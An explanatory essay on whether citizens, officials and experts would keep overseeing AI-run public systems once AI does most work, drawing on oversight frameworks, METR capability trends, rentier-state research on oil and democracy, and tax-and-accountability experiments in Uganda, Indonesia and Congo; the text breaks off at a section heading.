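# Why people would keep overseeing AI-run systems once AI does most of the work

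## What is oversight of AI-run systems, and what does work have to do with it?

Oversight means watching how a system or a government acts, judging it, and being able to correct it. People oversee AI-run systems, such as a public office where software decides most claims for housing benefit, partly because the law requires it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Other reasons come from earning a living. Working people pay the taxes a government spends, they can stop work, and many of them know from practice the tasks that software is taking over. If AI came to do most productive work, those reasons could weaken or disappear. It is unclear what would then keep citizens, officials and experts watching, and whether the people in charge would still have to answer for what they do.

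Abundance here means that AI produces most goods and services and most people do not need to work for a living. No society has lived that way, so the evidence has to come from partly similar cases: states funded by oil, people who receive cash without working for it, the unemployed, inattentive voters, and professionals who check machines.

### Oversight and accountability

Specialists often use "oversight" in a narrow sense. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for action. They measure its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. They write that such oversight "does not arise incidentally"; an organisation has to appoint people, train them and give them a place in its structure.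 The wider sense also includes citizens, who are not appointed to the role.

Accountability means that those who hold power must explain their acts, and that others can punish or replace them for those acts. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament questioning a minister. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* sets out the same steps and notes that the consequences can be rewards as well as penalties. It also quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who includes building the capability to sanction misconduct as part of accountability.

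Software is hard to treat as the accountable actor. Staff can retrain a benefits algorithm or switch it off, but it has no office to lose and no money of its own to forfeit, so the accountable party has to be a minister, an agency head or the firm that supplied it. Accountability can also exist without oversight, as when a minister remains formally answerable to parliament for the benefits office but no member asks about it for years.

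### A citizen, an official and an expert

A citizen, an official and an expert each see that office from a different position. The citizen applies for housing benefit and receives a refusal within seconds. She has to judge whether the refusal is fair, and perhaps whether the office is, from one letter and what her neighbours tell her. She can appeal, go to a newspaper, or vote against the government. The official who runs the office sees the daily totals, the complaints and the cases that the software marks as doubtful, and he can overrule a decision or suspend the software. The expert, who works for an audit body, samples a few hundred closed cases, calculates from the rules what each applicant should have received, and compares that with what the office decided.

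Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers that suit the official and the expert well. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. The citizen has no job in any of these layers, but they can depend on what she reports. In one of the framework's hospital examples, a compliance officer orders a model to be retrained after reading patients' reports. If claimants at the benefits office stopped complaining, its compliance staff would lose information that audit samples can't fully replace.

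### Motive, leverage and capacity

Motive is wanting to oversee, leverage is having the power to make officials respond, and capacity is having the skill to spot what is wrong. Gaube and colleagues draw a closely similar distinction. They hold that a person can intervene only with both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it, and they count motivation among the human factors that oversight needs.

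The refused applicant has a strong motive to challenge the decision but may not know that the software counted her income twice. The auditor would find the error in minutes but may lack the authority to make the office repay her. The official has the authority and probably the skill, but may still approve two hundred decisions in a morning because nothing happens to him whether they are right or wrong. More motive, skill or authority does little to make up for a lack of one of the others. Gaube and colleagues warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it creates an illusion of human control.

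The three affect one another over time. Someone who learns that complaints change nothing has less reason to complain, and someone who stops checking gets worse at it. In what economists call rational ignorance, weak leverage leads to weak motive, because staying uninformed makes sense when one person's attention can change almost nothing. Evidence seldom covers all three. A study of whether jobless people vote mainly concerns motive and doesn't show whether a government would listen to them. An experiment on how well people catch a machine's errors concerns capacity, and its participants usually have a reason to try because the experimenter pays them.

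### What work supplies

Work supports oversight in at least five ways.

| What work supplies | How it bears on the benefits office | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes the state needs | Wages help fund the budget, so a government has to keep the cooperation of the people who earn them | Leverage, perhaps motive |
| The power to strike or refuse | Caseworkers can decline to apply a rule they think unlawful, and workers elsewhere can halt services or production | Leverage |
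| Practised skill | A person who has assessed claims by hand recognises an odd result | Capacity |
| Workplace contacts | Colleagues compare letters, explain the rules and bring one another to meetings | Motive and capacity |
| Pay for professional checkers | A salary lets an auditor spend the week on other people's cases | Motive, and capacity through time and training |

Taxes give people leverage over their government even when they are indifferent to what it does. According to rentier state theory, a government that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue has less need to bargain with its people, because it needs little tax from them. Whether paying tax also motivates people to watch the government more closely is a separate question, and the answer could be no even if taxes do give them leverage.

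Government staff also have power because they can refuse orders. An order to cut off ten thousand claimants used to pass through many clerks, any of whom could object, leak it or work slowly. In an office with five staff and a capable AI system, far fewer people can do that. This leverage could therefore shrink well before abundance in any service that automates early, even if the dismissed clerks all find other jobs.

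Auditors' skill would probably fade after a delay. The first people to audit an automated office may have done its work by hand for years, but their successors will have learned the rules from manuals and the system's output. Pay for auditors depends least on how many people have jobs, since a state rich in machine output could still afford them. But somebody would have to insist that the state hire them and read their reports.

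Other supports for oversight do not come from work. Citizens who lose their jobs keep the vote, the right to appeal and the protection of the courts. The worry about abundance is that these legal powers may have relied on economic power more than people notice.

### How near the scenario is

AI may never do most productive work, and if it does, governments could respond in very different ways. Employment figures show no sign of a world without jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Some 163.6 million people had work, or 59.3% of the civilian population aged 16 and over outside institutions. Slightly fewer people were working than a year before, however, so the fall in unemployment did not come from new jobs. About 2.2 million more people were outside the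 labour force, neither working nor looking for work. Ageing, study and migration can all produce such a shift, and these totals are not enough to separate their effects from any effect of AI.

There are now 105.3 million people outside the labour force, and most of them can vote. Retirees, students and carers show that people can take part in politics without earning a wage. But they are weak evidence of how much political leverage people would have once AI does most of the work, because the state still needs the taxes and cooperation of 163.6 million workers.

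AI capability has changed much faster than employment. The nonprofit evaluator METR tracks capability with a time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, timed by how long human experts take, that an AI agent is expected to complete at a given rate, such as half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months and that its November 2026 update found some abilities still growing exponentially. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

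The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added uncertainty about how long the tasks take people to METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the variation between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Increases by the same factor may also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differed little in difficulty for AI, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

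A model that can complete long software tasks can't necessarily do every job, and models are weaker at some of the work of oversight. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that the models scored arguments less well than people did. METR now rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from clearly below it a year ago.

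Some researchers think people should prepare before the jobs disappear. They call the danger gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over their institutions as AI takes over the roles that gave them that influence. One of them called it "a civilization-scale problem" in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026).

### Two old expectations about free time

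People with nothing they had to do might watch their government more, or they might watch it less. Both expectations are much older than AI. The first is that free time would let people govern themselves better, since they could attend hearings and read audits. The second is that comfort would make them stop caring.

The best-known expression of the hope for leisure is John Maynard Keynes's essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Writing during the Depression, the economist predicted that living standards in progressive countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that humanity would then have solved, or nearly solved, the struggle for subsistence. Three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would satisfy any remaining need to work. (The average week in American private employment is still 34.4 hours.) People would have to learn to live "wisely and agreeably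 and well", and Keynes felt sure that they would with a little experience.

Keynes's essay is about the art of living and does not argue that leisure improves self-government. He hoped that economic questions would become a matter for specialists, "like dentistry", which suggests less public argument over them. He also admitted to "dread" about leisure, citing the rich of his own day, most of whom he thought had failed badly at it. He meant people with an independent income "but no associations or duties or ties". Many people now find all three through their jobs.

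In *The Liberty of the Ancients Compared with that of the Moderns*, a lecture given in Paris in 1819, the political writer Benjamin Constant linked political participation to leisure. He observed that the citizens of ancient republics voted on laws and tried their magistrates in person, and that slavery gave them the time to do so. Without slaves, he argued, 20,000 Athenians could not have gathered every day for public debate. Politics also filled hours that free men would otherwise have spent in miserable idleness. By the same reasoning, if machines did the work that slaves once did, citizens would fill the assemblies.

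Constant himself, however, warned that we, absorbed in private life, "might surrender too easily our right to share in political power" (in Jonathan Bennett's modernised English version). He reasoned that in a large country nobody can see the effect of a single vote, while commerce fills people's days and teaches them to satisfy their wants without the authorities. Modern citizens therefore value private independence and leave politics to representatives, much as a rich man hires stewards. Abundance would remove the business that kept Constant's contemporaries occupied, but people would still live in large countries and would have more private pleasures than before. Constant does not rank these causes, so his lecture can support either the expectation that people freed from work would turn to politics or the expectation that they would stay out of it.

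Constant did not think this outcome was inevitable. He wanted citizens to keep an "active and constant surveillance" over their representatives, with regular chances to dismiss them, and he wanted institutions to give people "both the desire and the power" to do it. He also believed they already had strong leverage, because governments needed credit and private owners could move their money out of reach. Under abundance, that leverage would presumably pass to whoever owned the machines. The rulers in Constant's lecture offer to relieve their subjects of "every sort of trouble except the trouble of obeying and paying". A government that lived on the output of AI could stop taxing them too.

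## Do governments that live off machines or oil answer less to their citizens?

The closest existing comparison to a state that lives on AI is a rentier state, named after people who live on rent without working for it. Several rentier states that live on oil collect almost no tax from their citizens. The evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive is fairly strong, but the evidence that it weakens established democracies is mixed. The effect on established democracies matters here because the United States is one, and many of the leading AI companies are based there.

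### How oil money could weaken accountability

Hussein Mahdavy, writing about Iran in 1970, defined a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits him with the modern definition of the term. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, narrowed it to states where the rent comes from abroad, the government receives most of it, and only a few people produce it while everyone else distributes or spends it. The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted this definition closely, since oil brought in more than 90% of their budget revenue but employed no more than 2 or 3% of their workers. Beblawi's co-editor Giacomo Luciani called such states "allocative" because their main economic role is to hand money out.

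Beblawi insisted on foreign money because people who live on rent from inside a country need a productive class there to support them. Oil sold abroad can support a country that has hardly any productive class.

Oil money weakens accountability first by keeping taxes low. Rulers then have less need to bargain with their people, and the people may have less reason to ask where the money goes. This argument is modeled on early modern England and France, where demands for representation grew as kings tried to raise taxes. Some specialists doubt that the model applies elsewhere. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand accountability from their governments. Heavy taxes there caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy.

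The government can also spend its money in ways that keep people quiet. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began buying land from the leading families to give them a stake in the new state, at prices Beblawi describes as "hardly related to market value". Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later adopted the same system. Ordinary citizens could expect a government job, and most got one. Someone with such a job has less reason to complain and more to lose by doing so. Generous spending may also keep business associations and civic groups dependent on the state, which leaves people without an independent organisation when they want to object.

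Oil can also pay for soldiers and secret police. Unlike low taxes and generous spending, repression doesn't depend on people losing interest in holding their rulers to account. They may want to do so as much as people anywhere else but be unable to.

### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross tested these ideas using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's score on a democracy scale from 0 to 10 with its fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the country's democracy score five years earlier. He estimated that oil lowered the score of a country as reliant on it as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points.

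He then added a measure of each proposed step to the calculation. If low taxes explain part of oil's effect, for instance, the effect should shrink once the calculation includes taxes.

| Proposed step | What it would change | What Ross measured | Oil's estimated effect after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | Rulers' incentives and citizens' motive | Share of revenue from personal and corporate taxes | 17% smaller |
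| Spending that buys quiet | Citizens' motive | Government consumption as a share of GDP | 7% smaller |
| Fewer independent groups | Citizens' leverage | Size of government relative to GDP | No change |
| Money for repression | Citizens' leverage | Military spending as a share of national income | 6% smaller |

Ross concluded that the results were consistent with the theory, but they leave most of oil's apparent effect unexplained. The influence of taxes faded when he used tax figures from two or three years earlier, which he took to mean that people react to a tax rise at once or not at all.

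A more serious weakness of the study is that oil was no longer statistically significant when Ross compared each country with itself over time, a result he reported in a footnote. The countries with the most oil differ from others in their history, neighbours and former colonial rulers, and some of those differences might explain both their lack of democracy and the apparent effect of oil.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pressed this objection in 2011. They used data from as far back as 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic after their oil income rose. They found no such pattern and concluded that there was no general resource curse.

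Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The big oil change* (2014). They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s but found a pronounced curse from about 1980. They argue that foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until governments in developing countries took over the industry in the 1970s. This fits the theory, since oil can't free a ruler from relying on taxpayers if a foreign company keeps the money. Without such a reason, a cut-off date chosen after seeing the data would normally be suspicious. Lall (2017), who estimated missing values instead of dropping incomplete cases, also found the curse only after the nationalisations.

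Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed the wider dispute. From 1960 to 1979, dictatorships with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies, but after 1979 those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. One team that Ross cites found that part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis had left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic. The two sides may also have been measuring different effects. Decades of high oil income seem to protect dictators, whereas a short boom has no consistent effect. A country that has had plenty of oil and no democracy for forty years provides little evidence for a study that looks only at changes.

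Ross thinks the causation is unlikely to run the other way, from dictatorship to higher oil production, because oil companies invest less in countries with bad governments. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries do.

The curse is not universal. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, drawing on work by Thad Dunning, reports that Latin America's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to democratise if they had oil. According to Ross, Dunning argues that oil revenue reassures wealthy elites in very unequal countries, who would otherwise fear that a democracy would take their property. Ross also notes that petroleum is the only resource researchers have consistently linked to less democracy. Other minerals bring in rents too, so a general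 theory about untaxed income should cover them. It doesn't, and nobody has carefully tested why, so there is reason for caution in extending the theory to AI.

The studies in Ross's review disagree about how oil affects countries that are already democracies. Some find that it makes them more stable, others find no such benefit, and a smaller number find that it stabilizes rich democracies with strong institutions but helps to break down poorer ones. Ross's 2001 estimates also show oil doing less harm to democracy in richer countries. If a country of twenty million people started exporting $10 billion of oil a year, its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points in five years if its initial income were $800 a head, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000.

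### Windfalls inside one country

Towns in the same country share a constitution, a legal system and much of their history, so comparing them avoids many of the problems of comparing nations. Brazil has been especially useful for this because its federal government gives towns more money once their population passes set thresholds, and towns just above a threshold are otherwise much like those just below it. Brollo and colleagues used these thresholds in 2013 to study the effects of windfall revenue, meaning public money that does not come from taxing local residents.

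Ross reports that a 10% rise in these transfers was associated with a 10 to 12 percentage point rise in the corruption that federal auditors found. Mayors were also more likely to win re-election, and candidates for mayor were less educated. Another study, of Brazilian oil towns, found that officials reported spending more on public services but that much of the money went missing.

Ross lists seven studies of this kind, from countries including Argentina, India and the United States. All found that windfalls helped local politicians stay in office. Voters might be rewarding mayors who could afford to do more for them. The Brazilian corruption results count against that explanation, as does a study from India in which higher mineral prices helped more candidates with criminal records win. But the advantage can be short-lived. In another Brazilian study, oil money helped sitting mayors through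 only one election.

These results are better evidence about democracies than any of the cross-country studies, but they cover only local government. Brazilian mayors still answered to national courts, and the corruption figures come from a federal programme that audited towns at random. A national government funded by windfalls would have no higher level of government to check it.

Most of this research examines what politicians do with windfalls, with little attention to what citizens want. One exception, which Ross also describes, is a survey study of 15 African countries. Where resource income rose, people thought the state was enforcing taxes less strictly, and they showed less demand for democratic government. A survey can't establish that the perceived drop in enforcement caused the drop in demand, but experiments on individual taxpayers can test that link more directly.

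### Norway and Kuwait

Norway is the usual example of a country that oil did not harm. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine discuss Norway in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays that applies rentier-state theory to AI. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 when it found oil, with little corruption, working courts and a press that followed what the government did.

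However, Norway never stopped taxing its people. Drago and Laine list it among the rentier states but put oil's share of state revenue at about 30%, far below the 90% that Beblawi reported for the Arab oil states. Most Norwegian workers also have jobs outside the oil industry. Norway is therefore good evidence that a strong democracy can absorb a great deal of oil money, but it shows little about a democracy that no longer needs its citizens' taxes or labour.

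Kuwait is closer to that condition, since its citizens pay no income tax. Under the theory, they should have lost interest in what their government did, but many did not. Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, who began the land purchases, also approved the 1962 constitution, which created an elected National Assembly. For decades its members questioned ministers in public, held up government plans and forced some ministers out of office. Beblawi, writing in the 1980s, thought the use of public office for private gain was less visible in Kuwait than in any other Gulf oil state.

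In May 2024 Kuwait's emir, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved the assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Earlier emirs had shut the assembly down in 1976 and 1986. Kuwaitis still had a motive to oversee their government, but they had little leverage when the emir closed the assembly, because the state did not depend on money they could withhold. Oil may not be the whole explanation, since rulers without oil have closed parliaments too. But Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil had made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their countries' merchants.

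### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine argue that AI able to replace human workers would be more like oil than the steam engine. Steam engines made workers more productive, so owners and governments still needed those workers. Advanced AI takes enormous capital to build, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and whoever controls it can earn money without employing many people. Governments and companies would then gain little by paying for schools, hospitals or wages. They call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse".

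One proposed warning sign that AI is making governments less answerable to their citizens is that they rely on AI companies for revenue as Saudi Arabia relies on oil. Oil provides about 75% of Saudi state revenue, whereas taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022.

This argument is almost entirely about rulers' incentives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the relationship between a state and its people. It distinguishes the influence people exert deliberately, such as by voting, from the influence they have because the state can't function without their taxes and their work as soldiers, police officers, judges and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second kind does more to keep governments attentive, and that people overlook it because no state has ever been without it. It could disappear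 without anyone planning its removal, because a government that kept people in these roles could fall behind rival states that automated them, and officials would find AI cheaper and more obedient than staff. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a narrower measure, a tax on AI use. Language models process text in small units called tokens, and AI companies often charge by the token. Under a 10% token tax, a company would owe ten cents for every dollar it charged. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after people who no longer earn taxable wages.

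Irwin and colleagues would exempt smaller firms from the tax and phase it in only when AI profits become very large, because it might discourage innovation. The United States or China might retaliate against countries that imposed it, so they suggest that groups of countries act together. They acknowledge that there is no reliable way yet to check whether companies are under-reporting their tokens or running models on their own machines.

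The token tax would replace lost revenue, but its effect on accountability would also be limited because the state would still depend on AI for its income. Citizens would pay some of the tax through higher prices, which might give them a reason to watch how the government spends it, but many would be paying with money the government had given them. The tax would apply only to final customers, so a firm that replaced its clerks with AI would owe nothing on the AI that did their work.

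### How far AI resembles oil

A government can seize an oil field, which can't be moved abroad. AI revenue would come from companies, which can record their profits in low-tax countries, as Irwin and colleagues point out. A government that relied on this revenue could be weaker than an oil state without its citizens being any stronger, because it would have to bargain for its income with a few firms instead of millions of taxpayers.

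Whether oil makes governments less accountable may depend on who owns it. Oil seems to have begun helping dictators stay in power only when their governments took control of it. Ross's 2015 review describes a study of five former Soviet republics, which found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Private ownership of AI might therefore prevent the classic rentier state, in which the ruler holds all the money, but it would not stop the owners from gaining the influence that taxpayers had lost.

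Beblawi required the rent to come from abroad, so his definition does not strictly cover a country whose AI companies earn their money at home. He required this because domestic rent depends on a large productive class, but AI could remove that dependence. A country that imports its AI, by contrast, would lose the taxes on its workers' wages, and most of the profits would go to companies in other countries.

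Established democracies would also enter this period with votes, courts and a free press. In December 2025 the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi raised this objection with Rose Hadshar, who studies the concentration of power at the research organisation Forethought. Qureshi could not see why people would give up political rights that had taken earlier generations decades to win. Hadshar agreed that countries like the United States would probably keep the vote, but she described a future in which elections decide little. In that future, parties use biased AI systems to choose candidates, the candidates compete over who will give jobless voters the most, and a small group of very rich people decides foreign policy and investment.

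Hadshar offered this as an illustration, not a forecast. The Brazilian studies support part of it, since money that voters had not paid in taxes did help politicians win elections. Norway counts against it. So does a 2019 study cited by Drago and Laine, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Lost economic leverage also may not be the most urgent danger, because a group could use AI to seize power or mislead voters without waiting for tax revenue to shift. Hadshar expects these dangers to reinforce one another, because people without economic leverage would find it harder to resist.

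Another objection is that abundance would make this matter less, because a very rich state could afford to treat everyone well. In their essay on the social contract, Drago and Laine accept that abundance could soften the effects. But they argue that greed and competition between states have no natural stopping point, and that people should worry about any arrangement in which they have no power. Rentier states differ greatly in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's fall in child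 deaths.

Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, argue that autocrats with oil share the wealth widely when they face a credible threat of revolt. If so, Omanis did well partly because their ruler had reason to fear them. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still protect citizens once AI could detect opposition early and drones could defeat an uprising.

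Their doubt points to the largest difference between oil and AI, which is that an oil state can do without most of its people's taxes but still needs some of them to guard the palace, staff the ministries and arrest protesters. The shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil wealth on the military and still lost power in the revolution of 1979. Soldiers and police can refuse orders just as clerks can, and Kulveit and colleagues add that a government risks losing their loyalty if it mistreats the communities they come from. Older military technology may also have affected how widely power was shared. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that scarce bronze weapons favoured small warrior elites, while cheaper iron allowed states to arm much of the population, after which power spread and inequality fell.

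Oil-rich governments still need people to serve as soldiers and clerks, and that need acts as a check on them. AI that did those jobs would remove it. A government could then depend on its people even less than Kuwait's does, however generously it paid them. The oil studies can't show how much further accountability would fall, because every state in them relied on human soldiers and officials.

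## Do people watch a government more closely when they pay for it?

Rentier-state theory usually assumes that paying tax makes people want to watch how the government spends the money. Researchers have tested this by taxing people, or staging a tax, and then giving them a chance to question or punish whoever controls the money. Most of these experiments found that tax makes people somewhat more demanding. For a future without wages, the reason for this effect matters more than its size, because only some of the possible explanations depend on taking money that people have earned.

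### Loss, information and ownership

People may watch a government more closely when they pay for it because they dislike losing money they have earned. Most people mind a loss more than missing out on an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion. A woman whose government wastes $100 of the tax on her wages has lost money she earned, whereas if it wastes her $100 share of the country's oil money, she has only missed out on a gain.

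People may also learn from a tax bill that the government has money, which level of government has it, and that officials are capable of collecting taxes. People who learn this may expect more from those officials and think it more worthwhile to ask for it.

Or paying tax may make people feel that public money is their own. People can feel this way about money from any source, including their country's oil, so they could object to waste without having lost anything themselves.

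A single tax payment can have all of these effects at once, which makes them hard to separate.

### Laboratory taxes in Uganda

Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, presents a simple model based on loss aversion. A citizen earns an income *y*, pays a share *t* of it in tax and receives public services worth *G*. She judges the result against her income before tax, so her gain or loss is *G* − *ty*. Any public service counts as a gain if she pays no tax, but if she does pay, she is worse off until the services make up for what she paid. Because losses hurt more than equal gains please, the same amount of misspending reduces her satisfaction more if she has paid tax. She punishes the government when this lost satisfaction, weighted by how much she cares about political action, outweighs the burden of acting.

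*Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda*, from Innovations for Poverty Action, describes how Martin tested the model in games with 371 people from three poor neighbourhoods of Kampala. In the tax game, a "citizen" received a wage of 1,000 shillings. The experimenter took half of it, doubled that amount and gave the resulting 1,000 shillings to a "leader". In the grant game, the citizen's wage was 500 shillings, and the leader's 1,000 came from outside. In both games, the leader then divided the fund between the two of them, and the citizen could spend 100 shillings to fine the leader 400. If the leader handed over 300 shillings, either citizen would have 800, but the taxed citizen would have 200 less than her wage and the untaxed citizen 300 more than hers.

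Taxed citizens demanded a share of the fund about 12% larger than untaxed citizens did before they would leave the leader unpunished. The difference was 30% among wage-earning men, who have the most experience of tax in Uganda. These figures measure how much people demanded, not how many punished the leader.

In another version, an observer who had paid nothing decided whether to fine the leader. Observers were no harsher when they saw a citizen taxed, so Martin concluded that loss aversion explained the effect of taxation, not a general belief that leaders should treat tax money with more care. But the observers also had no claim on the fund, so ownership could explain the result equally well. The game also made punishment unusually easy, since citizens knew exactly what the leader had done and could act alone for a small fee.

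Martin cites two Ugandan events from 2012 as signs that people behave similarly outside the laboratory. When almost $20 million of foreign aid vanished from accounts in the prime minister's office, the newspapers reported no protests. In the town of Lira, the city stopped collecting rubbish from market vendors who paid it fees. The vendors dumped rotting refuse outside City Hall, and collection soon resumed. But the vendors were losing customers because of the rubbish, so they had a reason to protest whether or not they paid fees.

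### A staged tax in Indonesia

For *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, Paler (2012) sent canvassers to the homes of 1,863 adults in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas, shortly before its 2010 election. The canvassers paid half of them 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40) for their time, then took back 4,000 as a staged tax and placed it on a board representing the district's budget. The others received 10,000 rupiah, paid no tax, and heard that 80% of the budget came from windfalls such as oil and central government transfers. Both groups therefore ended up with the same amount.

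Half of each group then learned how the district had spent its money in 2008, while the other half heard unrelated statistics. People had guessed that about 55% went on services and programmes for citizens, but the true figure was 30%.

Afterwards, participants could say whether they wanted to learn more about the budget. They could also mail a postcard telling the district government that they were satisfied or that it should do better. The mailbox was about a ten-minute walk away on average. Paler scored each person 1 for demanding improvement, −1 for expressing satisfaction and 0 for sending nothing.

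| Group | Wanted to learn more about the budget | Average postcard score |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall, no spending information | 73% | 0.71 |
| Tax, no spending information | 77% | 0.77 |
| Windfall, with spending information | 79% | 0.78 |
| Tax, with spending information | 85% | 0.75 |

Tax raised interest in the budget by 5 percentage points overall, and this gap between the two groups remained when people learned how the district spent its money. The spending information did close the gap in willingness to criticise the government by postcard. Tax did not affect how many people returned a postcard, which was 78% or 79% in both groups.

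Information about spending raised interest in the budget by 7 or 8 points, slightly more than the tax did, and it worked about as well on people who had paid nothing. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013), the published version of the study, concludes that people in the windfall group cared just as much about misused money once they knew about it.

Paler found little sign of loss aversion. People who feel a loss should be more willing to gamble to win the money back, but the taxed participants were not, and they did not feel more powerful either. They did believe that taxes made up far more of the budget (38%, against 10% in the windfall group), and slightly more of them said that the money belonged to citizens (80% against 77%). Paler therefore favours ownership as the explanation. This explanation is tentative because the difference in views on ownership is small and most people in both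 groups already thought the money was theirs.

Researchers have also rerun the analysis using Paler's data and code. They reproduced seven of eight claims, some only approximately, and could not reproduce the eighth even approximately, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a public record of replication attempts. Rerunning the analysis can reveal errors in the calculations, but only a new experiment could show whether the effects would appear again.

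### A real tax in Congo

Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* studies a real property tax, which a provincial government in the Democratic Republic of Congo began collecting from ordinary residents of the city of Kananga in 2016. The government randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods its collectors would visit. The collectors went door to door, wrote a tax number on each house and asked the owner to pay on the spot. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%.

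Residents could later attend a town hall meeting or leave an evaluation of the government in a drop box downtown. Doing either cost the average participant about a day's household income in transport and lost time. Participation was about 5 percentage points (31%) higher in the taxed neighbourhoods. It was measured an average of eight months after tax collection, and the effect showed no sign of fading. This is stronger evidence than the Indonesian survey answers, because people gave up time and money to take part.

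Payment does not seem to have caused the increase. Within the taxed neighbourhoods, owners who paid were no more likely to take part than owners who did not. This was still true when Weigel used random differences in who collected the tax, and in the collectors' bonuses, to isolate the effect of paying. The low payment rate alone doesn't rule out payment as the cause, since the payers could have produced a 5-point rise if nearly half of them had newly started taking part. Owners registered as taxpayers, however, were more likely to take part.

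One explanation is that the campaign signalled to residents that the state was capable. A government able to find and number thousands of houses might also be able to mend roads, so talking to it could be worth a day's income. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods did come to think that the government had more revenue and wasted less of it. The effect on participation was also larger where people had seen less of the state before. But households that collectors visited several times took part no more than those visited once, although they presumably received a stronger signal.

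Weigel thinks bargaining fits the evidence best. Once the government has asked an owner for tax, the owner can refuse to pay until it offers something in return. Most comments at the meetings were demands of this kind. One resident complained about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Bargaining can't be the whole explanation either, because people who had already paid also came. Weigel sees no conflict between the two explanations, but abundance would affect them differently. A government could signal its resources without collecting tax, but citizens can bargain only if it wants something they can withhold.

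A later study in Kananga, *Delegating Tax Collection Does Not Adversely Affect Demand for Accountability* (Ahrenshop, Bergeron and colleagues, 2023), gave 2,631 residents the chance to request a public audit of a cash programme for poor households. About 17% did, although delivering the form cost roughly a day's wage in transport. It made no difference whether state agents or local chiefs had collected their tax, or whether the form addressed them as taxpayers. Collectors had worked in every neighbourhood, so the study can't show how many residents would have asked for an audit if no tax had been collected. The results suggest that reminding people they are taxpayers does little to increase demand for audits.

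### Taxes that people don't notice

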